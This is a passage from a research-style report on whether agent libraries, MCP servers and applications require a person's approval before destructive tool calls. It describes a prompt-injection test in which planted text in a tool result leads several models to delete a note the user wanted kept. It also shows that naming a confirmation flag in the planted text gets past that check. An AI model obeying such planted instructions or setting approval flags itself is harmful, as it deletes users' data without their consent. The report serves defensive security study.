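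Confirmation doesn't seem to be more common in popular repositories, though. In the 200 most-starred repositories, 43% of flagged destructive tools had neither a check nor a label, compared with 34% in the others. Only 14% had a confirmation flag, compared with 29% in the others.

### Why a flag is not a person's approval

When a model calls a tool without setting its confirmation flag, the server rejects the call and sends the model a message such as "Set confirm=true to delete". The model can then repeat the call with the flag set, and the server carries out the deletion, all without the user seeing anything.

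Models often set the confirmation flag on the first call, before the server can refuse, because the tool's description already lists the flag as an argument. Yao and colleagues gave the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model a notes server with such a flag and had the user request a deletion. In 135 of 160 runs, the model set `confirm=true` on its first call without requesting confirmation from the user. This did no harm because the user wanted the note deleted, but a model that had misread the request or was following a planted instruction could set the flag just as easily.

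Some servers use a more elaborate version that returns a preview of the deletion with a token, which the model has to send back to go ahead. The study groups these with flags, since a returned token proves that the model received the preview but not that a person read it. The same applies to a `dry_run` argument that is on by default if the model can turn it off.

A server can steer the model directly towards the confirmation flag, as the documentation for cappylab, a small project, shows. cappylab requires the environment setting `MCP_DRY_RUN` to be false and the argument `__confirm` to be true before an action can run. When it blocks a call, the server returns an error message with instructions for the agent to set both values this way. Only the exact word `false` turns the dry run off, so a typo leaves it on. But an operator has to turn it off for the agent to do real work, and on a host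 without elicitation the only remaining check is then `__confirm`, which the model controls.

Flags still have some value. A refusal can interrupt an accidental call, a preview can reveal that the model chose the wrong note, and a careful model may stop to ask the user. Okta (2026), which makes software for managing logins and employee accounts, relies on the model to ask. If a host can't show the server's question, the server returns data "for the LLM to handle confirmation". The model then decides whether to ask anyone, even though the approval step was supposed to be a check on the model.

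### Servers that ask the user

Elicitation is the only way within MCP for a server to put a question to a person. Just 36 of the 1,000 repositories mention it, and Yao and colleagues read all of them. They found 178 tools, in 21 repositories, that ask before a destructive action. Of these, 168 tools in 19 repositories do so by default. If the host can't relay the question, those 168 tools behave as follows:

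| Fallback | Tools |
|---|---|
| Accept a flag or token from the model | 100 |
| Proceed | 30 |
| Refuse | 38 |

130 of the 168 tools (77%) can still run without a person's answer. The counts are unweighted, so one large server could shift them a lot. The result is similar by repository, as 13 of the 19 have at least one such tool.

The study's weighted shares for tools that ask for confirmation, 0.2% and 0.5%, are probably too low. The extractor recognized only 44 of the 178 such tools, and the check of 40 repositories happened to include none of those it missed. Both shares also exclude the 100 tools that fall back to a flag, which the study counts in the flag group. Still, 178 tools are few compared with the 16,711 that the extractor found.

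A server's announcements may not make clear what it does when it can't ask for confirmation. Okta's release notes for March 2026 describe the feature as human oversight and list deactivating users among the operations that now require explicit confirmation. But the server's test code shows that it deactivates or deletes a user without confirmation if the host doesn't support elicitation or the attempt to ask ends in an error (Okta, 2026). According to a comment in the tests, the server keeps this earlier behaviour because user accounts never had a separate confirmation tool. An administrator who read only the release notes would expect at least the model to ask for confirmation.

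MongoDB warns customers not to assume that a prompt will appear before its server performs a risky operation. If the host can't show a prompt, the server runs the tool anyway, including for `aggregate` queries that write data. A read-only database role still blocks those writes.

Harness, which makes software for building and releasing other software, uses both policies in one server. Its *Approvals and safety* first says that the server stops an operation when it can't get confirmation, but later limits this to deletion. On hosts without elicitation, the tools that create, update and execute all go ahead. Being strict about deletion makes sense, but running the wrong release could do as much damage.

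### A Kubernetes server that proceeds when it cannot ask

Yao and colleagues cite an MCP server for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The server's confirmation rules allow an action by default when the host doesn't support elicitation. A mistaken deletion in Kubernetes can take a service offline.

According to Kubernetes MCP Server's *Configuration Reference*, operators write rules that can match a tool by name, every tool with a destructive label, or the underlying request to Kubernetes. A rule that matches requests can, for example, require confirmation for any deletion in `kube-system`, the area that holds Kubernetes' own components. Such a rule avoids the gap in Couchbase's list because it applies to the deletion whichever tool the model chose.

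The setting `confirmation_fallback` determines what happens when the server can't ask for confirmation. The default, `"allow"`, runs the action and logs a warning, while `"deny"` blocks it. The documentation's example sets `"deny"`, but an operator who writes only the confirmation rules gets `"allow"`. If the server then can't ask, the rules have no effect, and the only sign of this is a log entry after the action has run.

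The looser default is defensible because refusing would also block actions that the user had already approved in the host's own dialog. But an operator who writes a rule for `kube-system` has decided that those deletions need a person's approval, and running them without asking overrides that decision. The server also has settings that remove destructive tools or allow only reading, and neither depends on the host.

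Red Hat's server for OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, leaves human approval to the host. The documentation from OKD, the open-source project behind OpenShift, recommends that outside hosts require it for every write operation.

### A QGIS server that leaves the question to the host

QGIS is an open-source program for making maps and analysing geographic data. Its MCP server has 125 tools, including `execute_code`, which runs any Python code inside QGIS, and one that deletes map features. The server can ask for confirmation before running these tools, but by default it doesn't, even when the host could display the request.

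The QGIS MCP server was once stricter about confirmation. QGIS's *Version* (2026), a catalogue entry from March, lists a fix for the server failing open on hosts that don't support elicitation. In August, a new release (QGIS, 2026) turned the server's own confirmation off by default, so that destructive tools "no longer prompt twice". The developer, nkarasiak, says in *QGIS MCP* that this is because "your client already asks before running them". Operators can restore the prompt by setting `QGIS_MCP_AUTO_CONFIRM` to 0.

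The double prompt was a nuisance, and people who have to approve everything twice may stop reading the prompts. The server couldn't skip its question only where the host had already asked, because MCP doesn't carry that information. Turning the server's question off for everyone suits users whose hosts do ask. But nkarasiak also lists opencode, a coding agent, as a compatible host, and Yao and colleagues found that opencode has no approval step for MCP tools by default.

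## How a library's default reaches the finished product

When a tool server's developer leaves approval to the application, as nkarasiak did for QGIS, the application's developer needs to have built an approval step. Many have not, and some may never have considered it, because a library that runs tool calls by default lets them finish the product without deciding whether to require approval.

### From a missing setting to a shipped product

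Suppose a small company builds the notes assistant on such a library:

1. A developer copies the shortest example from the documentation, replaces its tool with `delete_note`, and sets nothing about approval because the example doesn't either.
2. The developer asks the assistant to delete a test note. The model returns the call, and the library runs it without raising an interruption.
3. The test passes. No approval request has reached the application, so the developer has no reason to build a screen for one or to store paused runs.
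4. The company releases the assistant, which can now delete customers' notes without approval.

Nobody at the company decided that the agent should act without approval. To catch the problem, a colleague reviewing the code would have to notice that the line requiring approval is missing, and code review helps less here than usual. Majeed and colleagues point out that a program using an ordinary library contains the calls it makes, so a reviewer can find every line that deletes a note. In an agent, the model chooses the call while the program is running.

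With Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which refuses such calls by default, the test in the second step would fail. The developer might well then allow the tool, but the permission would be a line of code that a colleague could question.

The company can also catch the omission with a test for unapproved deletions or a rule that every new tool that changes data must have an approval setting. For MCP tools, a reviewer first has to find out which servers the application uses. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of applications list their servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`, so an automated scanner can't rely on the name.

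Chat SDK's *Tool Approval* describes a chat application with a ready-made approval screen, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because the screen appears only for tools on which the developer has set `needsApproval: true`.

### What the user can see

Customers who never see an approval prompt can't tell whether the developer exempted harmless calls, put the agent in a sandbox or did nothing. They also can't see the library's approval setting unless the developer builds a control for it.

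Some products, such as the code editor Zed, let users choose which tools run automatically and which need approval, according to Zed's *Tool Permissions*. In Glean, a workplace assistant, an administrator makes that choice for agents. The setting covers a whole pack of actions at once, according to Glean's *Run without user confirmation*. An administrator who wants agents to create tickets without approval, but not to do anything else in the pack without it, has to set up a separate pack for that action. The employees whose records the agent changes may never see that setting.

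### How many applications have an approval step

To find applications that connect to MCP servers, Majeed and colleagues ran 46 GitHub searches for typical phrases and pieces of code, the last on June 11, 2026. They dropped projects with fewer than ten stars or less than 10 KB of content, which left 6,994 candidates. Many of these were tool servers, documentation or unrelated projects, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 read each project's README and most relevant files to pick out the applications. In a test on 68 projects they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 missed two of the 21 applications and didn't wrongly include any other projects. The final set has 1,723 applications.

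The researchers then read 50 of these to identify the controls developers use, and used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to look for the same controls in the rest. In a random sample of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct. For human oversight, the model received at most 20 files per application and could label an approval step as present only if those files clearly showed one, so the study may have missed some approval steps.

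Of the applications, 90.8% had logging and 77.2% had a list for enabling or disabling servers or tools, but only 37.2% had an approval step. The table shows how these controls combine.

| Controls in the application | Share |
|---|---|
| Logging, list and approval step | 32.3% |
| Logging and list, no approval step | 40.0% |
| Logging only | 16.4% |
| None of the three | 3.5% |
| Other combinations | About 8% |

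The explanation that developers forgot a setting best fits the 20.0% with neither a list nor an approval step. It fits the 40.0% with logging and a list less well, because their developers built a control over tools. Majeed and colleagues suggest that developers prefer controls that the user sets in advance to ones that interrupt the agent. A list is also easier to build than an approval step.

The study also found that 81.1% of the applications use an official MCP SDK, while the rest implement the protocol themselves. This is weak evidence about library defaults, because an MCP SDK only handles messages between the application and the tool server. It isn't an agent library, and Majeed and colleagues don't report which agent libraries the applications use.

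Developers who use the official SDK can still add an approval step. The study counted 638 applications with an approval step and 324 that implement the protocol themselves. Even if all 324 had an approval step, about 300 other applications with one would still use the official SDK.

### Two chat applications, with and without a dialog

In outline, the code that Majeed and colleagues compare from NextChat and ChatMCP does the following:

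```
# NextChat
run_tool(server, request):
    write the request to the log
    return send(server, request)

# ChatMCP
run_tool(server, request):
    approved = show_dialog(request)
    if approved:
        return send(server, request)
    discard the request
```

NextChat uses the official MCP SDK, which sends whatever request the application passes to it. ChatMCP's developer wrote the MCP messages by hand and added an approval dialog and switches for turning off individual servers and tools. Two applications are too few to show whether writing the messages by hand is related to adding these controls. But NextChat's developers could add a dialog without replacing the SDK, since the pause for approval would go in their own function, just before it sends the request.

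### The 25 popular applications

Yao and colleagues surveyed 25 applications. The table below groups them by type and by what each does by default when the model calls an MCP tool.

| Type | Asks the user | Decides from tool labels | Model decides | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents for the terminal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coding tools in an editor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chat, workflow and other applications | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

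Eight of the 11 coding tools in the first two rows have some check by default, compared with one of the other 14 applications, the chat application Jan. This is probably because coding tools run shell commands on the user's own computer, so their makers had to think about approval early and could apply the same step to MCP tools. Well-known applications with no approval step include LibreChat, Open WebUI, n8n and Dify.

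Three of the 16 applications without an approval step ask for approval in narrower cases. LobeHub asks about shell commands on a blacklist and about files that hold passwords or keys. Cherry Studio asks about certain tools on its own file server, which is off by default, and Kilo Code asks only in its planning and question modes. All three would still run a call to `delete_note` on a server that the user added without asking for approval.

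Majeed and colleagues found no approval step in 62.8% of applications, and Yao and colleagues found none in 16 of 25, or 64%. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because Majeed and colleagues counted any approval step that existed in the code, whereas Yao and colleagues counted only those that were on by default.

Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop application 5ire as an application with an approval step, in which the user can allow a tool always, never or once. Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two teams may have examined different versions, but an approval step that starts switched off would also explain both results.

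The studies also covered different applications. Yao and colleagues hand-picked popular coding agents, chat applications and workflow platforms. Of the applications in the larger study, 21.6% are developer tools for building or testing AI systems, and 9.7% are infrastructure such as programs that manage MCP servers. Some of these may have no user to ask for approval. If Majeed and colleagues had counted only approval steps that are on by default, their figure of 37.2% would probably be lower.

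### OpenHands and its SDK

OpenHands is an open-source agent for software development. Its makers also wrote the SDK that runs its tool calls, so readers can follow the default from the library to the product. In OpenHands' API reference, *On Conversation Update* lists `NeverConfirm` as the default `confirmation_policy` for a conversation. Yao and colleagues traced the calls into the SDK and report that the finished application has no approval step for MCP tools by default.

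A product can override this setting, as OpenHands' own command-line program does. OpenHands' *Terminal (CLI)* lists "Always ask for confirmation" as the program's default, which users can turn off with `--always-approve`. But OpenHands no longer actively maintains the program, and its *Quick Start* directs people who want a maintained local installation to Agent Canvas instead.

OpenHands' *Security*, a page on the SDK's architecture, labels `ConfirmRisky` as the default policy instead of `NeverConfirm`. Under `ConfirmRisky`, an action waits for approval if its risk rating is high or unknown, and the page gives file deletion as an example of high risk. A developer who built on the SDK and relied on that label would expect the agent to ask before deleting a file, but under `NeverConfirm` it wouldn't.

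OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation* warns that adding a security analyzer, the component that rates each action's risk, doesn't fix this, because an analyzer alone does not change when the agent asks. The developer also has to set the policy. In the analyzer that uses a language model, the model making the call also rates the call's risk, passing the rating as an argument. This analyzer shares the weakness of a confirmation flag on a tool server, since a model that follows a planted instruction could rate the deletion as low risk. For cases like this, OpenHands also offers analyzers that use fixed rules.

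OpenHands' sample program for approvals is better than those of several other vendors because it asks a person and treats a missing answer as a refusal. But near the end it switches to `NeverConfirm` to demonstrate the setting, then sends the agent an instruction to delete any files created during the conversation. If a developer copies the whole program, the agent will need approval to list files but can delete them without it.

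### Qwen Code and the prompt it inherited

Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba's Qwen team, began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, which asks the user before every call to an MCP tool. The Qwen team later added a mode in which a language model decides whether to allow a call, instead of the user. The team presented this mode in version 0.16.0, in May 2026, as a way to interrupt users less often, and said that everyone in the field now wanted agents to finish their work "without babysitting".

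According to Qwen's *Auto Mode*, edits to files inside the project and calls to read-only built-in tools run immediately. A classifier, which is a language model, assesses the risk of all other calls. A call to `delete_note` on an MCP server is neither a file edit nor a built-in tool, so the classifier would decide whether it runs.

Auto Mode was at first one option among several. Qwen's *Approval Mode*, from version 0.17.0, lists five modes and recommends one called "Default" for most development work. When Yao and colleagues examined a later version, a new installation started in Auto Mode. The developers had replaced the approval step their application inherited, so an approval step in the original code doesn't guarantee that products derived from it will have one.

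In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed developers' actual approvals in security tests and in an analysis of real sessions. Outperforming hurried users would be a good reason to switch, but a person no longer sees most calls before they run.

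In both cases a product team deliberately made the change and announced the new mode, whereas a developer who leaves out an approval setting has nothing to announce.

### What a library update can change

An update can give a product's developers an approval step they lacked. MongoDB makes Compass, a desktop program for working with databases. In *Update ai sdk to at least 5.1.0-beta.22 or 6.0.0-beta.29*, a task in the company's issue tracker, Bodenstein explains that the team needed a newer version of Vercel's library to make tool calls wait for approval. Every suitable version was still in beta at the time. Vercel lists "tool execution approval" as a new feature in the library's changelog. Developers on earlier versions had to write their own approval step or go without one.

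In version 7 of the AI SDK, Vercel then moved the setting. Vercel's *Migrate AI SDK 6.x to 7.0* tells developers to stop using `needsApproval` on ordinary tools and to set `toolApproval` on the agent or call that uses them:

```
// Version 6: the setting is part of the tool
deleteNote = tool({ needsApproval: true, ... })
streamText({ tools: { deleteNote } })

// Version 7: the setting is part of the call
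deleteNote = tool({ ... })
streamText({
    tools: { deleteNote },
    toolApproval: { deleteNote: 'user-approval' }
})
```

Vercel made this change so that developers can vary the rule between requests, for example to be stricter with some users. But developers now have to remember the rule in more places. If three agents in a product use `deleteNote`, the code needs one setting in version 6 and three in version 7. A fourth agent using the same tool would delete notes without approval until someone added a rule for that agent.

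Developers also have to move `needsApproval` themselves. Vercel's announcement, *AI SDK 7*, includes a command to migrate version 6 applications "automatically". The command runs codemods, which are scripts that rewrite old code, but none of the 32 codemods in the migration guide moves `needsApproval`. The guide warns that codemods may not cover everything, and Vercel also publishes instructions for AI coding agents.

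Vercel states that the old names of several other settings it replaces still work in version 7, but it describes `needsApproval` only as deprecated, which usually means that the setting still works but will be removed later. A team that upgrades should therefore test a deletion before releasing the product. If a library ignored an old approval setting without reporting an error, the product would start deleting notes without asking, and users might see the missing prompts as an improvement.

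TanStack has also changed how approvals work in its AI library. Its *Migration* guide offers no codemod and tells developers to update the server and the approval screen together. If a team updates only the server, a run could pause for an approval that the old screen doesn't handle properly. This would block the action, which is inconvenient but safer than running it without approval.

### Does the library's default cause the product's?

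Many libraries and products run tool calls without approval. This could be because developers keep the libraries' defaults, or because developers who want few interruptions choose libraries that don't require approval. Library authors and product makers may also both be responding to users who dislike prompts. Some of the 25 applications may not use an agent library at all, since OpenHands is the only one for which Yao and colleagues identify a separate library that runs the calls.

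A finished product may keep its library's default or change it. OpenHands' main application has the same default as its SDK, while its command-line program asks for approval even though the SDK doesn't. Majeed and colleagues found an approval step in hundreds of applications, which also shows that developers often add one. A default can still matter a great deal to developers who never look at the setting, but neither study estimates how many do this.

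Neither study measures how much each application is used, so one with a million users counts the same as one with ten. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis by Stein of 177,436 MCP tools, in which tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. A larger share of calls can therefore do damage, but the figures don't show how many of those calls a person approved.

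Neither team changed a library's default and then measured the products. A researcher could do this by asking two groups of developers to build the notes assistant with copies of one library that differ only in their approval default. The researcher would then count how many of the finished assistants delete a note without approval, and how many developers in the stricter group switched approval off. A library that reversed its default in a new version would allow a similar comparison among real products. Vercel's move to `toolApproval` doesn't allow one, because tools without an approval setting ran automatically both before and after it.

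## What happens when library and server defaults meet

One database server in MCP's official registry has a tool that drops an entire database. The server first asks the user to confirm through elicitation, but drops the database anyway if the host can't relay the question. By default, the coding tool Cline, the chat application LibreChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel neither relay such questions nor ask for approval themselves, so a model running in any of them can drop the database without approval.

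Yao and colleagues describe this case and estimate how often defaults combine this way. They paired each of the 269 destructive tools from their study of tool servers with each of the 41 hosts from their survey (25 applications and 16 agent libraries). For each of the 11,029 pairs, they worked out whether a person has to approve the call under the default settings.

### The pairing rule

In outline, the rule works like this:

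```
outcome(host, tool):
    if host asks before calling this tool:
        return "host asks"
    if tool has its own approval channel:
        return "server asks through its own channel"
    if tool uses elicitation and host shows the question:
        return "server asks by elicitation"
    if tool refuses without a person's answer:
        return "server refuses"
    if host is Qwen Code:
        return "classifier decides"
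    return "runs without approval"
```

The tool that drops a database has a different outcome in each of three applications. The code editor Zed prompts the user for approval. Open WebUI has no approval step but shows elicitation questions, so the user sees the server's question. In LibreChat, none of the conditions applies, and the tool drops the database. If the server's author had made the tool fail when it gets no answer, the LibreChat user would see an error instead.

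A server's own channel, such as an approval web page, works with any host. Elicitation, in which the server asks the user through the host, is less dependable. Google ADK and five other libraries can show the question only if the developer supplies a function to handle it, so the study counts them as unable to ask by default. Qwen Code is in its own category because a language model decides instead of a person.

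### How many pairs run without approval

The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome. Each tool counts in proportion to the number of registry tools it represents, and each host counts equally.

| Outcome | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Host asks | 31.9 | 19.5 |
| Server asks by elicitation | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Server asks through its own channel | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Server refuses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
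| Classifier decides | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Runs without approval | 60.7 | 74.9 |

The figure for applications is easy to reconstruct. Sixteen of the 25 applications, or 64.0%, have no approval step, so 64.0% of the pairs would run without approval if servers did nothing. Subtracting the pairs in which the server asks or refuses gives the result:

```
64.0 - 2.0 - 0.9 - 0.4 = 60.7
```

(This assumes that all of those pairs involve the 16 applications, which is very nearly true.) All the confirmation code in the servers therefore lowers the figure by only about 3 points. The drop is about the same for the full list of hosts, from 78.0% (32 of 41 have no approval step) to 74.9%.

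Yao and colleagues don't give a figure for the 16 libraries alone, but it follows from the other two:

```
(41 x 74.9 - 25 x 60.7) / 16 = 97.1
```

In about 97% of the pairs of a library and a destructive tool, the tool runs without approval. None of the 16 libraries requires approval by default, so in the remaining 3% the server requests it or refuses the call. Servers can rarely request approval by elicitation, because fast-agent is the only one of the 16 libraries that shows elicitation questions without extra code. The 97% applies when a developer copies the minimal example and leaves the approval settings unchanged. Turning on the library's approval option for MCP tools moves that program's pairs to the first row of the table.

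### How much the list of hosts matters

The researchers chose the 25 applications by hand, and each accounts for 4% of the pairs. Replacing one that never asks for approval with one that always does would lower the 60.7% by almost 4 points.

They also tried a longer list, adding seven closed-source applications: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Devin Desktop, Junie, Kiro and LM Studio. The share for applications then falls to 47.5%. The original 25 are no safer than before. The seven newcomers contribute almost no unapproved pairs, so including them lowers the average:

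```
25 x 60.7 / 32 = 47.4
```

The evidence for these seven applications is weaker because their source code isn't public, so the researchers had to rely on documentation. Defaults also change, as when Anthropic switched Claude Code to auto mode on several plans. When one application makes such a switch, about 3% of the pairs move from "host asks" to "classifier decides". The 47.5% doesn't change, although a person now sees far fewer calls. For the 25 open-source applications, counting the classifier's pairs as unapproved would raise the share from 60.7% to 64.6%.

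The choice of tools matters less. Adding the destructive tools that the researchers' script missed raises the share for all 41 hosts from 74.9% to 77.3%, because none of the added tools prompts the user for approval.

A bigger limitation is that this analysis counts pairs of hosts and servers rather than calls, so a pair that nobody has ever used counts as much as one that thousands of people use every day. People also don't combine hosts and servers at random. The developer of the QGIS server turned off its confirmation because they believed that hosts prompt for approval. If most of that server's users have such a host, the actual risk is lower than random pairing suggests. It would be higher if people who dislike prompts choose both hosts and servers without them. Measuring the actual risk would require records of real calls, which neither the registry nor the source code contains.

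### Checking the defaults by running the software

All of these shares come from reading code. The runs in which four libraries deleted "old draft" without asking were part of a larger check by Yao and colleagues, with seven hosts and three versions of the notes server. One version only labelled `delete_note` as destructive, another asked by elicitation and refused without an answer, and the third required a confirmation flag. Six of the hosts gave these results:

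| Host | Label only | Elicitation | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Deleted | Refused | Model set the flag |
| LangChain's MCP adapters | Deleted | Refused | Model set the flag |
| mcp-use | Deleted | Refused | Model set the flag |
| fast-agent | Deleted | Question shown, note kept | Model set the flag |
| opencode | Deleted | Refused | Model set the flag |
| Codex CLI, with no user present | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

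The seventh host, the coding agent Crush, showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and so did Codex CLI when a user was present. Cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion.

In the elicitation column, the refusals blocked a deletion that the user had requested. This happens with a strict server on most hosts today. The server can't confirm a reasonable request, so the task fails.

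The runs matched the source code the researchers had read, with one exception. The opencode source they read could show elicitation questions, but the version they ran, 1.19.5, couldn't yet. An installed host may therefore have a different default from its latest source code.

### Deleting a note that the user wanted to keep

In those runs the user wanted the note deleted, so the missing approval did no harm. In the prompt injection test that followed, `list_notes` returned a planted instruction to delete a second note, "tax records 2025".

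They presented the instruction in four ways: as a note from the account's owner, as a standard attack message from the AgentDojo benchmark, as a housekeeping rule and as an error message. There were also three server conditions. One was the server with only a label, and the other two used the server with a confirmation flag, with planted text that either named the flag or didn't. Each combination ran five times on each of the four libraries in the table above:

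```
4 presentations x 5 runs x 4 libraries = 80 runs per condition
80 runs x 3 conditions = 240 runs per model
```

The next table shows how many times each of five low-cost models deleted the second note.

| Model | Label only (of 80) | Flag, not named (of 80) | Flag, named (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 58 | 77 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 51 | 53 | 153 |
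| Mistral Small | 43 | 17 | 41 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models deleted the tax records in 40% of 1,200 runs. Excluding DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which never attempted the deletion, they did so in 479 of 960 runs, or about half. Among the others, the rate ranged from 4% for Gemma to 90% for GPT-4o-mini.

The choice of library made little difference, as one would expect of software that passes on every call. With the four models that attempted the planted deletion, each library ran it in 105 to 126 of its 240 runs. On the server with only a label, all 180 attempts at the deletion succeeded, so the outcome there depended entirely on whether the model followed the planted instruction.

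The confirmation flag stopped 42 of 169 attempts when the planted text didn't mention it, but only 3 of 175 when the text named it. GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small, which often didn't repeat the call with the flag set, accounted for 40 of the 42 stopped attempts. An attacker can find the flag's name in the code of any open-source server, so the second result better represents a deliberate attack.

### Would other models do better?

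These rates come from one small test and don't transfer directly to other models or tasks. In *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark for planted instructions, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 33.8% of runs, compared with 90% in the small test, and against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4%. Both tests found a wide gap between models, but a given model's rate depends heavily on the attack and the task.

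For the same reason, the zero for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doesn't mean the model is immune. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares conventional attacks, which pursue a fixed goal, with attacks whose goal is close to what the user asked for. On AgentDojo's tasks, conventional attacks succeeded against this model on the first attempt 2.2% of the time. Attacks that aimed for a slightly wrong result succeeded on the first attempt 16.4% of the time, and within three attempts 32.2% of the time.

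Stronger models resist attacks better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the previous version. But *On Task, Off Track* reports higher rates for Claude Opus 5. Attacks close to the user's task succeeded within three attempts 7.5% of the time on AgentDojo and 16.5% on a second benchmark, AgentDyn. Choosing a better model can reduce the number of bad calls, but with approval off, the library runs any that the model still makes.

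### Does an approval step stop the attack?

Yao and colleagues tried the planted instruction only on libraries that don't require approval, so they didn't measure how many deletions an approval step would have prevented. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They tested six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, on two programming tasks, with traps hidden in the project's files and in outside services. One document, for example, falsely described emptying a job queue as a necessary part of a repair. They ran each agent with its approval checks on and with them skipped, then examined which of the attacker's intended effects had occurred.

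With approvals skipped, 95.6% of those effects occurred, compared with 29.2% with approvals on. A second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the approval requests in place of a person. A tired user might approve more of them than the model did, and someone who knew the project well might approve fewer.

The reviewer also interfered with legitimate work. The agents passed 77.1% of the checks on their actual tasks with approvals on and 95.4% without them. The effect varied by agent. Without approvals, Gemini CLI's score rose by only 2.3 points and Claude Code's fell by 0.8, yet the attacks succeeded more often on both.

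### Three changes to the defaults

Yao and colleagues recalculated the pairs under three possible changes. The table shows the results for the 25 applications, in percent. The first two columns of figures cover destructive tools. The last column covers tools that the script had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be. It gives the share of pairs in which the user still has to answer a question.

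| Change | Runs without approval | Server refuses | User asked about a harmless tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host shows elicitation questions | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Every host asks unless a label marks the tool as safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every server refuses without an answer | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

(The 0.7% for refusals is higher than the 0.4% in the earlier table because it includes cases where the host has already asked.)

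#### Showing every question from a server

If every host showed elicitation questions, the server from the start of this section would work as its author intended, and LibreChat's users would see the question before they lost a database. The overall share of unapproved pairs would fall only slightly, because most destructive tools have no question for the host to show. The share would fall more for libraries than for applications. Repeating the earlier calculation with 69.1% for all hosts and 56.7% for applications gives about 88% for the 16 libraries, instead of 97%.

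The change adds little burden for users. It adds under 3 points to the questions about harmless tools, and no server would have to refuse a call because its question couldn't be delivered. Server authors would also have one less reason to let a tool proceed without an answer. The calculation leaves out this effect because it holds the servers constant.

#### Asking about every tool without a safe label

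The second change has by far the largest effect of those that leave the tools usable. A host would ask for approval before using any tool unless the server labels it read-only or non-destructive. This follows MCP's rule that an unlabelled tool counts as destructive. Codex CLI already comes close to this behaviour, skipping approval only if a tool is labelled read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and limited to a closed set of systems.

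The share of unapproved pairs would then be 5.4% both for applications and for all 41 hosts, since every host would follow the same rule. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that are mislabelled as safe and have no confirmation in the server. Including the destructive tools that the script missed raises the share for all hosts to at least 10.6%. It could be higher, because the researchers had no labels for some of those tools and assumed that the host would require approval for them. Hosts could catch some of the mislabelled tools by exempting only those marked read-only, but users would then see even more approval prompts.

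This would mean more prompts for users. The share of pairs in which a host or server prompts the user about a harmless tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%, largely because many tools have no labels. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those that users install through npm, a package manager for JavaScript, and managed to start 195 of them. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no labels.

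Servers that run remotely look better partly because of one publisher. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools on such servers and found that 26.0% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of those tools and had labelled every one. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share is 47.2%.

The 82.6% figure may understate the nuisance because it covers only tools that looked dangerous enough for the script to flag, and a name such as `list_notes` isn't enough to trigger a flag. A host following the rule would also ask before listing notes if the server had left that tool unlabelled, and an agent may read many times before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands,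 so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But a user who has just approved twenty harmless calls is less likely to read the next one closely.

Better labels would remove many of these prompts, and the work per server may be modest. Of the 194 servers with tools in Afsar's sample, 72 labelled all of their tools and 122 labelled none, which suggests that server authors treat labelling as a single job that they do or skip. If hosts began asking about every unlabelled tool, more server authors would have a reason to add labels, but they would also have a reason to label an unsafe tool as safe, to spare their users a prompt. The 5.4% figure depends on labels staying as they are and on server authors being honest.

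#### Making every server refuse

The third change removes all unapproved calls. Every destructive tool, except the few with their own channel, would request approval through elicitation and reject the call if it got no answer. But 18 of the 25 applications (72%) don't show elicitation questions by default, so 71.0% of the pairs in the table would end in a refusal, after allowing for the tools with their own channel. For all 41 hosts, the figure is 79.4%.

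Zed, Gemini CLI and four other hosts ask the user for approval themselves but can't show a question from the server, so some of those refusals would come after the user had approved. These cases make up 14.4% of all pairs across the 41 hosts. The declaration of approval that Yao and colleagues propose adding to MCP would prevent these refusals but not the others.

Under the pairing rule, combining the first and third changes would leave no pair unapproved or refused, because every destructive tool would request confirmation and every host would display the request. But developers would have to add a confirmation step to thousands of servers and change most hosts, and users of hosts that already prompt for approval would have to approve the same deletion twice. The second change requires nothing new from server developers, although their labels would determine how often users see an unnecessary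 prompt.

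## Should a library ask by default?

A host's default determines most of these outcomes, and a host built on an agent library starts with the library's default. None of the 16 libraries that Yao and colleagues examined asks for approval before a tool call. Their maintainers could change that in a single release, and there are good arguments for and against doing so.

### The case for leaving approval off

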